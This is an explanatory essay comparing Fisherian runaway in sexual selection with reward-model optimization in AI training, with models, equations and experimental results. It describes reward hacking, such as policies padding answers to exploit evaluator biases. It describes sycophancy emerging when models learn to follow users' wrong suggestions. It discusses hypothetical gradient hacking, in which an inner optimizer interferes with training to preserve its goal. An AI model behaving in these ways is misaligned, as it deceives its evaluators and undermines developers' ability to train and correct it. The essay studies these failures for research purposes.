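# Where the comparison between Fisherian runaway and AI proxy optimization breaks down

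## Fisher's runaway process and how it came to be applied to AI

Fisherian runaway is a process in sexual selection in which a mating preference and the ornament it favours push each other to extremes. The usual example is the peacock's train, which peahens prefer even though it uses the male's energy and exposes him to predators. Charles Darwin attributed such ornaments to female choice but had no good explanation for where the preference came from. In 1915, Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, proposed that the preference evolves too, because offspring inherit it together with the ornament. He developed this explanation in 1930.

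By 2022, people discussing artificial intelligence were using Fisher's runaway process as an analogy for AI training. When developers train a model hard against an imperfect measure of quality, its output can come to exaggerate whatever the measure rewards. How far the analogy holds depends on biological details that people often leave out when they retell the peacock story.

### Fisher's argument

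Suppose the males of some bird species differ in tail length, and a longer tail at first helps a male a little for reasons unrelated to mating. Hens that prefer longer tails then have slightly fitter sons, so the preference spreads. Once enough hens share it, long-tailed males also get more matings. Tails can then evolve past the length that is best for survival, as long as longer-tailed males gain more offspring through extra matings than they lose through early death.

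The feedback comes from inheritance. A hen with a strong preference for long tails tends to mate with a long-tailed male. Her chicks inherit genes for long tails from their father and genes for the preference from her. Chicks of both sexes carry both sets of genes, though only the sons show the tail and only the daughters act on the preference. After some generations, the two sets of genes occur together in the same birds more often than they would by chance. When long-tailed males outbreed the others, they also pass on the preference genes they carry, so the preference strengthens and long-tailed males gain still more matings. Fisher concluded that ornament and preference would advance together at increasing speed until something stopped them.

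In the standard version of Fisher's process, a hen gains nothing herself from being choosy. The male contributes only genes, and she raises the same number of chicks whichever male she picks. Her preference spreads only because it is inherited along with a trait that is spreading.

Veller, Muralidhar and Haig (2020), in *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection*, describe the same process at the level of the gene. They draw on an old thought experiment about a "greenbeard" gene, which gives its bearer a green beard and causes the bearer to help anyone else who has one. The gene spreads because this help goes to other carriers. A preference gene works similarly. It causes females to mate with ornamented males, who are more likely than other males to carry the gene themselves because many of them had a choosy mother and an ornamented father. The gene in females thereby raises the mating success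 of its copies in males. Without the statistical association between ornament and preference, the gene would have no such advantage.

Their simulations also show why the preference has to be fairly common before a costly ornament can spread. In one set-up, males with two copies of the ornament gene were a fifth less likely to survive than plain males, but the choosiest females were three times as likely to mate with them. When the ornament gene started at a frequency of 5% and the preference gene at 25%, the ornament spread and the preference rose behind it, but when the preference gene started at 15%, the ornament died out and the preference declined.

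### Lande's model

Fisher published the argument only in words, but he set out a simple mathematical version in letters to Charles Galton Darwin. Henshaw and Jones (2020) describe this version in *Fisher's lost model of runaway sexual selection*. It contained inconsistencies, but it produced a runaway once Henshaw and Jones corrected them. Biologists instead built on a model that the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande published in 1981. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, count twenty further models built on Lande's framework over the next two decades.

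Write t for the average male ornament and p for the average female preference. Let s be the total selection on the ornament, meaning the matings a bigger ornament wins set against the survival it costs. G is the genetic variance of the ornament, that is, how much males differ in the inherited part of it. B is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference, a measure of how strongly the two sets of inherited values go together across individuals. In each generation:

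change in t = ½ × G × s

change in p = ½ × B × s

The factor of one half appears because only one sex expresses each character (Lande and Arnold, 1985, *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*). The second equation contains no selection on the preference itself. The preference changes only in response to selection on the ornament, and B determines how strongly it responds.

Evolution stops wherever s is zero, which happens when the mating advantage of a larger ornament cancels the reduction in survival. A larger ornament needs a stronger preference to maintain it, so these balance points form a line. On a plot of preference against ornament size, the line has slope α, which is steep when natural selection on the ornament is strict and females are tolerant. A population away from the line moves along a path of slope B/G. If B/G is less than α, the path meets the line and the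 population settles there. If B/G exceeds α, the preference grows faster than is needed to hold the ornament steady, so selection for the ornament strengthens every generation and the population runs away.

In an invented example, s = 0.05p − 0.01t, where t is the ornament's distance above the best size for survival and p is how far a typical female's favourite male exceeds the average male. Setting s to zero gives p = 0.2t, so α is 0.2. G is 1, and the population starts with a modest preference and no exaggeration (p = 1, t = 0). In the first generation, s is 0.05 and the ornament grows by 0.025, whatever the value of B. In later generations, its growth depends on B.

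| Covariance B | After 278 generations | After 555 generations | After 833 generations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | t = 10, p = 4 | t = 30, p = 10 | t = 70, p = 22 | runs away |
| 0.1 | t = 5.0, p = 1.5 | t = 7.5, p = 1.8 | t = 8.8, p = 1.9 | settles at t = 10, p = 2 |
| 0 | t = 3.8, p = 1 | t = 4.7, p = 1 | t = 4.9, p = 1 | stops at t = 5, p = 1 |

With B = 0.3, selection on the ornament grows by a quarter of a percent per generation, and so it doubles about every 278 generations. With B = 0.1 it shrinks at the same rate. With B = 0 the preference never moves, and the ornament climbs to the point where a fixed taste can no longer pay for it. (Preferences can also shift through social experience, which opens a route to runaway without genetic covariance, as Bailey and Moore (2012), in *Runaway sexual selection without genetic correlations*, showed.)

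In the middle row, the covariance is too weak for runaway, but the final ornament is still twice as large as it is with a frozen preference. An extravagant ornament is therefore poor evidence that a runaway took place. Mead and Arnold suspect that settling is more common in nature than runaway because it needs less extreme genetic values.

Roff and Fairbairn's *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* (2014) gives further reason for doubt. They simulated populations of 10,000 individuals in which each female could inspect only a limited number of males, and the genetic correlation between preference and ornament was generally below 0.2. At a correlation of 0.2, the invented case reaches B = 0.3 only if preferences have more than twice the genetic variance of ornaments. Roff and Fairbairn concluded that rapid joint evolution is unlikely in natural populations,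 but most likely in species whose males gather to display. Lande's condition correctly predicted which simulated populations would run away, except when females judged males relative to the average and natural selection also acted on the ornament. In those simulations, the predictions were off in one direction or the other, depending on how many males each female sampled. The invented case is of that kind, so its threshold of 0.2 is best read as approximate.

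### What ends a runaway

Nothing in Lande's equations stops the runaway in the first row of the table. In real populations it does stop, and Fisher gave two reasons. The ornament can reduce survival so much that the loss cancels even a very strong mating advantage. Or ornaments can kill so many males before the breeding season that the survivors have few rivals, and being preferred no longer brings many extra offspring. Fisher expected the standstill to last far longer than the runaway before it, so most ornaments seen today would be the products of runaways that ended long ago.

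A runaway can also use up the variation it depends on. It "needs somewhere to run" (*Beauty beacon*, 2023), because choosy females have nothing to select if every male looks alike. In the corrected version of Fisher's own model, Henshaw and Jones found that for some parameter values ornament and preference rise only until selection has depleted the genetic variance, while for others they grow exponentially or faster. Similarly, in simulations by Veller and colleagues without mutation, the ornament gene quickly reached every male and the preference stalled. When mutation restored some plain males, the preference kept spreading. Why males in real species stay so varied under strong female choice remains a puzzle, called the lek paradox after the display grounds where males of some species gather.

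If being choosy causes females to lose time or offspring, selection acts directly on the preference, and the line of balance points can shrink to a single point. In some models, the ornament is not exaggerated at that point and females have no preference. For a while theorists thought this nearly ruled out Fisher's idea, but Mead and Arnold report later models in which runaway still occurs despite these losses, and others in which ornament and preference cycle endlessly, growing for a period and then shrinking. None of these limits on runaway requires anyone to notice that tails have become too long.

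### Training against a reward model

In AI, the system being trained is the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The evaluator, which scores those outputs, may be a person, a rule-based check or another AI model. Often it is a reward model, which developers train to predict human or other judgements of quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual loop for learning from human feedback. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The updated policy then produces new responses, and the loop repeats.

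The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the developers' goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses separate notation for the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and the proxy reward, which is built from human annotations, AI labels or programmatic checks. Early in training, a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality, but later the policy reaches unusual outputs for which a high reward no longer reliably indicates quality.

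The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* traces the law to Charles Goodhart, who wrote about statistical regularities collapsing once people use them for control. The corresponding failure in training is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score through flaws in the evaluator without doing what the designers wanted. Suppose that human raters somewhat prefer longer answers because they are often more thorough. A reward model trained on their ratings may reward length itself, and a policy trained against that model will learn to pad its answers.

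Response length corresponds to the peacock's tail, and the reward model's bias toward longer responses corresponds to the peahen's preference. If the reward model stays fixed during training, though, its bias is like the frozen preference in the bottom row of the table.

### Kidd's peacock post

In *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* (2022), AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd drew the comparison at length, though for a different purpose. Gradient descent trains most AI models by adjusting their internal numbers in small steps towards a better score. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical failure in which an optimizer with its own goal forms inside the model during training and interferes with gradient descent to keep that goal. For instance, it might make performance drop whenever training moves the model away from the goal, hiding the benefit of the change.

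In the post, natural selection corresponds to the training process, general fitness to the training objective, and the peahens' choice to the inner optimizer, with tail size as its proxy goal. Kidd reasons that death by predation gives evolution only sparse and late feedback about which birds are fit, whereas a large tail is visible at once, so selecting on tails is a quick substitute. Tails then grow beyond the size that is useful. Smaller tails would make the birds more agile, but any male with a smaller tail loses matings, and this local penalty hides the improvement much as an inner optimizer might hide one. A peacock moved to a habitat with harsher predation would fare worse than its plainer ancestors, which Kidd likens to a model that did well in training and fails in deployment.

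This puts the peahen inside the trained system. A reader used to thinking about reward models would more naturally put her outside it, as the evaluator. Kidd's post also encourages that reading by describing runaway as evolutionary pressure "hacking" an easily measured proxy.

Kidd concludes that Fisherian runaway is not gradient hacking in the full sense, which involves an agent pursuing its goal, because no agent chose large tails. Kidd also acknowledges that runaway can boost more or less arbitrary traits, harmful or otherwise, and that the preference may have begun by chance. Gradient descent doesn't use a population, although genetic algorithms (a training method that breeds and selects among many candidate solutions) may have something similar. Natural and sexual selection are also probably noisier than gradient descent and more prone to getting stuck, so it is unclear whether a model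 would get stuck as badly in training. Kidd still uses the comparison to argue that, in local search, a proxy that is easy to acquire and useful at first can become entrenched and have bad side effects without any scheming. A trait that dominates in an AI system therefore need not be there for a purpose.

The post says little about covariance. Its one sentence about inheritance says that females gain from choosing large-tailed males because their sons will have large tails and attract mates. The post omits the other half of Fisher's mechanism, in which offspring also inherit their mother's taste, so its remark about populations reads as a minor caveat. The remark matters more than that because covariance is an association across the individuals of a population, and B is undefined without one.

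The gap led one commenter on *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI safety, to write that the process made no sense. Suppose a visible trait X is best for survival at 0, but the other sex has come to favour X = 0.5. The best mate is then one at 0.5, because the next generation will want that value in one's sons. "That's stability, not positive feedback," the commenter wrote. If survival is also taken into account, the best choice falls somewhere between 0 and 0.5, which makes the feedback negative.

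One reply suggested that strong selection for high X might gain "momentum", so that the preference persisted for several generations after the trait had become harmful on balance. The commenter agreed that a population starting far below the optimum might overshoot it, but expected selection to correct the preference soon afterwards. Nobody in the thread mentioned that daughters inherit the preference.

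Lande's model shows that the objection is only partly right. The commenter uses game theory to work out what a female should choose, given what other females choose. Mead and Arnold warn that this method fails for sexual selection when the outcome depends on genetic details. Females in Lande's model don't choose the best response to other females' choices. Females with above-average preferences mate with males with above-average ornaments, and as long as those males still outbreed the rest, the stronger preference spreads along with them. A shared preference for 0.5 then rises. This involves no momentum, because the change in each generation depends only on selection in that generation.

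The commenter does have a point about tastes with a fixed peak. Lande and Arnold distinguish a preference for males some amount above the current average, as in the invented case, from an absolute preference for one particular size. Under an absolute preference, females reject males whose ornaments overshoot that size, and runaway requires B/G to exceed α + 1. If the other numbers in the invented case stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 1.2, and the population with B = 0.3 settles at an ornament of about 1.1 instead of running away. Runaway is still possible, but only if preferences vary genetically more than ornaments do. The commenter is right when B is zero, because the taste then stays fixed and the ornament stops evolving.

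## What theory says about covariance and Goodhart's law

In the usual set-up for training against a reward model, nothing corresponds to Lande's covariance B. The policy and the reward model have separate parameters, and when a long answer gets a high score, the training algorithm adjusts only the policy's. The two models have no offspring that could inherit a tendency to write long answers from one and a preference for them from the other. Rewarding a trait therefore does not by itself make the reward model score that trait more highly.

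That alone does not rule out runaway, because in some biological models a preference can follow a trait without shared inheritance.

### Runaway without shared inheritance

In the model by Bailey and Moore, a female's preference depends on the males she has met as well as on her genes. A coefficient, ψ (psi), measures how far her preference shifts for each unit of ornament those males carry. It lies between −1 and 1. In the symbols of Lande's model, the preference now changes by two routes:

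change in p = ½ × B × s + ½ × ψ × G × s

The second term is ψ times the change in the average ornament. As tails lengthen, females meet longer-tailed males and raise their preference in response, whatever genes they carry. The population runs away if B/G + ψ exceeds α, so ψ can cause runaway without any covariance if it exceeds α. In the invented example used for Lande's model, where α is 0.2, setting ψ to 0.3 and B to zero gives the same numbers as the table's runaway row. A negative ψ counteracts the covariance, so with B at 0.3 and ψ at −0.2, the population settles as if B were 0.1 and ψ were zero.

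Bailey and Moore's main example is the field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus*. In some populations, a mutation leaves many males unable to sing, so the genes of the local males determine how much song a young female hears. Females become choosier after hearing attractive songs, which makes ψ positive. But estimates of ψ range from about −0.6 to 0.4 across populations of the species, and in 2012 Bailey and Moore knew of only three studies that had estimated ψ for any kind of mate choice. Their model shows that runaway can happen this way, but it doesn't show that this is common.

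The model would explain why biologists have had trouble finding the covariance that Fisher's argument needs. Studies of red jungle fowl, collared flycatchers and the fruit fly *Drosophila montana* found less of it than expected, or none. Roff and Fairbairn found only four estimates of the genetic correlation between preference and ornament that measured both on the same scale. Two were for the collared flycatcher, at 0.02 (standard error 0.17) and 0.29 (standard error 0.32). The others were 0.16 for the wax moth and 0.51 for the Texas ground cricket. These figures are too imprecise to show whether strong correlations are rare in nature.

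In their simulations, between 87% and 99% of the parameter combinations gave a correlation below 0.2, depending on how females searched for mates. High correlations occurred only when females were very choosy and could inspect up to 100 males. Real females inspect far fewer, with an average of 4.5 males across 20 species and three for peahens.

Some of the same simulations produced enormous ornaments with almost no correlation. In these, each female preferred males whose tails were a certain amount longer than the average of those she met. When long tails did not reduce survival, the correlation never rose above 0.02, yet the average ornament moved 167 standard deviations, while the preference moved about three. A preference for "longer than average" favours a longer tail every time the average rises, even if the preference hardly changes. When long tails did reduce survival and females could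 sample 20 or more males, tails still grew until fewer than 1% of males survived. Roff and Fairbairn attribute this to a flaw in the classic model, which assumes that females lose nothing by searching ever longer for ever rarer males.

The same can happen in AI training with a frozen evaluator. If the evaluator ranks the policy's answers against each other and favours longer ones, it will keep rewarding length however long the answers get. Extreme output is therefore not evidence that the evaluator's preference has changed.

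For a frozen reward model, ψ is also zero, because scoring an output doesn't change the model's parameters. But a human rater who reads padded answers for months may come to expect them, which would make ψ positive, or may tire of them, which would make it negative. Retraining the reward model on the policy's recent outputs can also make what it rewards depend on those outputs, and the theory doesn't determine the sign of this effect.

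Runaway doesn't require a mating system either. Bailey and Kölliker's *Social runaway* models a "badge", such as a young animal's begging, and the food or help that it draws from others. The animals are unrelated, the genes for the two traits start out independent, and no mate choice brings them together. Runaway can still occur if donors respond strongly enough to the badge. This model is closer to AI training than the peacock is, since an evaluator and a policy do not mate. AI training lacks the inherited covariance that drives Fisher's version of runaway, but runaway remains possible wherever the policy's outputs can shift the evaluator's taste.

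### The covariance that training does have

Training does produce another kind of covariance. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it by treating every possible pair of prompt and response as a member of a population. A pair's share of the population is its probability, which depends on how likely the policy is to produce that response. Let s be the amount of some trait in a pair, for example 1 if the response flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the average of s. Let ω be a pair's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the step, so the average of ω is 1.

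The trait level after the step is the average of ω × (s + Δs) over the old population, where Δs is any change in the score of the pair itself. Subtracting the old average of s gives:

ΔT = average(ω × s) − average(s) + average(ω × Δs)

Because the average of ω is 1, the first two terms together are the covariance of ω and s. So:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average(ω × Δs)

This is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe evolution. The first term is selection and the second is transmission. The transmission term is zero for a trait that depends only on the text, such as flattery, because the same response is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can be nonzero for a trait inside the model, because training may change how the model represents the same text.

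In an invented example of the selection term's effect, an evaluator checks answers for correctness and ignores length. Of 100 equally likely answers, 50 are correct, and 40 of those are long. Of the 50 wrong answers, 20 are long. If one training step makes each correct answer 20% more likely and each wrong answer 20% less likely, the share of long answers rises from 60% to 64%. The covariance is 0.04, which accounts for the whole change. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, in which a trait that the reward does not target changes in frequency because it tends to occur in responses that training reinforces.

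The researchers tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and except in a control run, each prompt included a user's suggested answer. In separate runs, the suggestion was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Only correct answers earned reward. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 fixed questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and recorded how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the user had suggested it.

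Models trained on suggestions that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. In the 10%, 25% and control runs, the effect stayed near zero. The covariances at each step added up to within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the suggestion.

The pattern makes sense if the model often could not do the sums. The sample question has four options, so a guess is right a quarter of the time, and following the user's suggestions earns more reward than guessing only if they are right more often than that. In that case, deferring to the user was itself a way to earn reward, which makes this an impure case of hitchhiking. A simulation in the same paper gives a cleaner case. It used 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and gave every answer a hidden quality and a trait correlated with that quality. Only quality determined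 the reward, but the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

A second experiment tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model through 20 steps of training on arithmetic word problems. The researchers froze the layers that produced the features, so the transmission term was zero. Features that were associated with reward at the start generally became stronger, and those associated with failure became weaker. Predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

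These close matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the Price equation is an identity and holds for any change in a trait. The experiments therefore tested whether a sample of responses is enough to estimate the covariance. The calculation also needs the model's probabilities from after the training step, so it can account for a change only after it has happened. Soubki and colleagues say that forecasting a whole training run would require further assumptions.

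The equation can be used to state more exactly how training differs from Fisher's process. Lande's equation for the preference is the selection term for that trait. This term can be nonzero because hens differ in their preferences and also carry genes for tails. In AI training, the members of the population are prompts with responses, and a frozen reward model scores them all by the same standard. That standard is the counterpart of the hens' preference, but it doesn't vary across the population, so it can't covary with anything in it and its selection term is zero. Bailey and Moore's social effect would belong in the transmission term, since daughters' preferences differ from their mothers' when the males around them have changed.

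In Fisher's process, the preference is the trait that hitchhikes, not the ornament. Soubki and colleagues use the long-tailed widowbird's tail as an example of a trait that hitchhikes on fitness, but the experiment they cite is evidence against this. In 1982, Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and those males mated more successfully, so the tail itself was attracting females.

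In AI training, a trait can increase because it is correlated with reward, but the evaluator's preference for that trait doesn't change. Consistent with this, the internal features levelled off after three to five steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving. In a runaway, selection on those features would have strengthened, although 20 steps is a short run for detecting that.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

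Goodhart's law concerns a different relationship, between a proxy and a goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization destroying the statistical relationship between the two, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Random error in the proxy is enough to cause the regressional form of Goodhart's law. When the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, choosing high proxy scores also selects for large errors. Suppose that quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width centered on zero. A response that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2. This effect occurs with every inexact proxy, but it does not make the selected responses worse than average.

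Extremal effects occur when selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, raters may have preferred longer answers because they had only compared one paragraph with three, and nobody had checked whether they would still prefer longer answers at thirty paragraphs. Causal effects come from the regulator's own intervention, as when a teacher changes grades and so raises the measure without improving what students know. Adversarial effects require another agent with its own aims, such as people who breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

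All four failures can occur even when the proxy is a fixed function. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) also hold both the proxy and the true reward fixed. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. When every randomized policy is available, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or, trivially, one of the two rewards rates every policy equally. With a limited set of policies, a useful proxy can be unhackable. Hackability means only that a harmful change of policy exists, and training may not find it.

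Hitchhiking differs from all of these because it can occur even when the reward measures what the designers want. In the hypothetical example of the 100 answers, correctness may be exactly what they want, but the answers still get longer.

### Are peacock tails failed proxies?

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) groups sexual selection and Goodhart's law under the term proxy failure. A regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents by a proxy for it. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and some ways of raising it do not serve the goal to the same degree. In sexual selection, the regulator is the choosing sex, the agents are the displaying sex, the proxy is the signal, and the goal is a fit mate.

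Some of their cases fit well. Females in many species of fish and bird prefer males with red and yellow colours, which may indicate health and usually come from pigments called carotenoids. Some male fish make other pigments that look similar and may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that intensify the colour without extra pigment. The females cannot always tell the difference. This resembles reward hacking, and it can happen without the preference growing stronger.

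Fisherian runaway fits less well. John and colleagues class it as an instance of a "proxy treadmill", an arms race in which agents find ways to produce a signal with fewer resources and regulators respond by demanding more of it or adding new tests. In its minimal form, the treadmill requires a conflict of interest between low-quality males and choosy females, but Fisher's process requires no differences in quality and no cheating. Fisher's argument is also about the link between trait and preference, which the treadmill doesn't need.

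The classification also depends on the goal we assign to the peahen. A cumbersome tail is a poor guide if the goal is healthy chicks. If the goal is as many grandchildren as possible, a long tail could be an accurate proxy even during a runaway, because the sons of a plain male, even a healthy one, would attract few mates. Lande's model supports this only in part. Long-tailed sons leave more offspring while selection favours longer tails, but not once the population reaches the line of balance points.

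In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, a commentary on the article, Pernu (2024) argues that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how broadly one views the system. In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) reply to the commentaries as a group and maintain that the different cases reflect one core phenomenon.

In the argument about grandchildren, a son with a long tail really is more successful because other hens like long tails, so their shared preference creates part of a long tail's value. In AI training, by contrast, a reward model's preference for longer answers doesn't make padding useful to the user. Developers can therefore call padded answers a failure without first deciding which goal to assign.

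### Fitness is not a reward function

In AI training, a reward is a number that some process calculates for an output and feeds into a rule for updating the model. Nothing calculates an animal's fitness and uses the result to adjust the animal. Fitness describes how well animals of a certain kind reproduce, and that reproduction is itself the change in the population. Despite this difference, comparisons between evolution and AI training often treat fitness as evolution's reward function. Soubki and colleagues do so loosely, describing the reward as an animal's expected number of surviving descendants.

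The mismatch appears in the Price equation derivation, where the counterpart of fitness is ω, the factor by which a response becomes more or less likely. Reward is only one of several influences on ω, so two training runs with the same reward can have different values of ω if they differ in learning rate or in the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

The objection doesn't affect the mathematics of hitchhiking, because the equation has no term for reward, but it does weaken the idea that peacocks show evolution "missing its target". John and colleagues acknowledge that a peahen may only act as if she were pursuing her offspring's fitness, and they defend talk of goals in biology as an efficient way to explain what animals do. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but it doesn't mean evolution has a designer whose intentions a long tail could frustrate. Fisher's process doesn't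 need a designer, and Lande's equations include an ornament, a preference and the selection between them, but no term for anyone's goals.

### What each account requires and predicts

| Account | Needs a separate goal? | Evaluator's taste | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | Yes | Can stay fixed | The proxy score becomes a worse guide to the goal |
| Trait hitchhiking | No | Can stay fixed | A trait spreads if it covaries with reinforcement, even if the evaluator ignores it |
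| Fisher's process | No | Must change | Taste and trait grow together, and run away if B/G exceeds α |
| Runaway through exposure | No | Must change | The same without covariance, if ψ exceeds α |

The accounts also differ in how the process can start. Goodhart's law assumes a measure that once tracked the goal. A runaway can start from a preference that arose by accident, because Lande's equations also hold for such a preference. A runaway in AI could likewise start from a quirk of the evaluator unrelated to quality, such as a tendency to give higher scores to answers that contain a certain phrase.

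Optimizing against a fixed evaluator can also produce extreme outputs, so researchers would have to measure the evaluator to tell runaway from an ordinary Goodhart effect. They could keep a set of old responses that differ in length but not in quality, and have the evaluator score them at intervals during training. If the evaluator is fixed, the extra score it gives for length stays the same while the policy's answers get longer. In a runaway, that extra score also increases, because the policy's answers have become longer. To establish that cause, researchers would need a comparison run in which they update the evaluator in the same way but on responses whose length does not change.

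## Experiments with fixed, retrained and related evaluators

Researchers do not seem to have run that exact test, but several groups have compared training runs that treat the evaluator differently. Some runs freeze the evaluator, some keep retraining it on labels from an outside source, and some retrain it on labels the training process itself produces.

### Frozen evaluators

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of optimizing for too long against a frozen reward model. Because human ratings would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and scored the policy's responses with both models.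 The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They fitted a formula to the gold score for each of two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the policy itself does not change. It writes n responses, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy. Let d measure how far the outputs have moved from those of the original policy. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) With fitted constants a and c, the formulas are:

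best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − c × log d)

The constant a sets the early gain and c the later loss. With invented values of a = 1 and c = 0.2, for example, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting value at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller c, so the decline came later and was gentler. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a larger policy as for a smaller one.

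The height of the peak also depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best gain in true quality grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This quantity rises by only 40% when the number of comparisons increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy, so the law may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

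Neither group updated its reward models during optimization, so a growing preference cannot explain the results.

### Retraining with outside labels

True quality can fall steeply. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics problems, and compared a frozen reward model with one updated alongside the language model. With the frozen reward model, accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of problems, dropped from 58% to below 52% around step 120, just as the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum of 1.0. Accuracy ended at 29.7%, below the 54.6% that the model had scored before this training. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

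Each update trained the reward model on pairs of responses to score the right one above the wrong one. A rule-based program called Math-Verify compared the policy's responses with a reference answer, and one that it accepted became the positive example. To make the negative example, a copy of the original language model rewrote that response to reach a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checked the result. In a separate test of Math-Verify, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct (96%), but it rejected 204 other correct responses, often because it could not extract the answer.

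The check ties the reward model to a standard that does not change with the policy. The pairing probably helps too, because the wrong response is a rewritten version of the right one. The two are likely to be similar in length and style, so the reward model learns little about those features from comparing them. Its accuracy on a fixed set of test problems stayed around 89.7% throughout.

A policy trained on the rule-based check alone reached 57.55%, only half a point below the run with the updated reward model. Most of the advantage over the frozen evaluator could therefore come from the information in the check rather than from updating the reward model.

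Many tasks have no such check, so developers need fresh judgements of the policy's latest outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated this over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, a 7-billion-parameter model stood in for human raters and labelled new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a new reward model on the labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Over-optimization shrank over the rounds but did not vanish. Keeping the labels from every earlier round and training on all of them together helped most. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable than continuing with the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

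In a runaway, later rounds would have been worse than earlier ones. With accurate labels on new outputs, they were better.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) are less optimistic about retraining. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* describes "alignment collapse" as a loop in which the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly, and retraining on those outputs reinforces the errors.

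Their analysis starts from the fact that the policy's outputs are the reward model's next training data. The gradient, the direction to adjust the policy's parameters to raise its score, therefore has two parts. The standard part treats the reward model as fixed and makes outputs that currently score well more probable. The other part, which they call parameter steering, accounts for the policy's influence on the future reward model. A change in the policy changes the training data, which changes the reward model's parameters and therefore the scores the policy receives. Ordinary training methods use only the standard part.

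Parameter steering looks dangerous at first, because it gives extra credit to outputs that will push future scores up. It seems to invite the policy to corrupt its own evaluator. Gauthier and colleagues nevertheless argue that it corrects the policy, and the explanation lies in the labels. In their model, retraining compares each score with the output's true value. Suppose that a padded answer scores 8 but is worth 5. Retraining on it pulls the score down towards 5, so parameter steering counts against the answer. An answer that scores 3 but is worth 5 gains from retraining, so parameter steering counts in its favour. In a simplified version of their formula, the adjustment for each output is:

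adjustment = −(score − true value) × sensitivity

Sensitivity measures how strongly the score for that output responds to changes in the reward model's parameters.

The argument depends on accurate labels. If raters had grown used to padding and gave the same answer a 9, retraining would raise the answer's score, and parameter steering would favour padding. The exact formula is also less reassuring than the simplified one because it includes an output's effect on the scores of all the others, and an accurate label for one answer can still lead the reward model to overrate similar ones.

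The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization, restores the missing part as an adjustment to the score. The main test used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest adjusted score. A frozen copy of the original model stood in for the human raters, and the "true value" of a response depended on how much probability that copy assigned to its words. One version calculated the adjustment from this copy's preferences, and the other estimated it from how the reward model's scores had changed at its last update. A separate language model then compared each version with ordinary retraining, using the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

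| Adjustment | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the raters' preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated from score changes | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version used the simulated raters' preferences both to retrain the reward model and to choose responses, an advantage that ordinary retraining lacked. The second version is the fairer test, and its lead is small. Both rows compare finished models from single training runs, so they do not establish that quality under ordinary retraining got worse over time.

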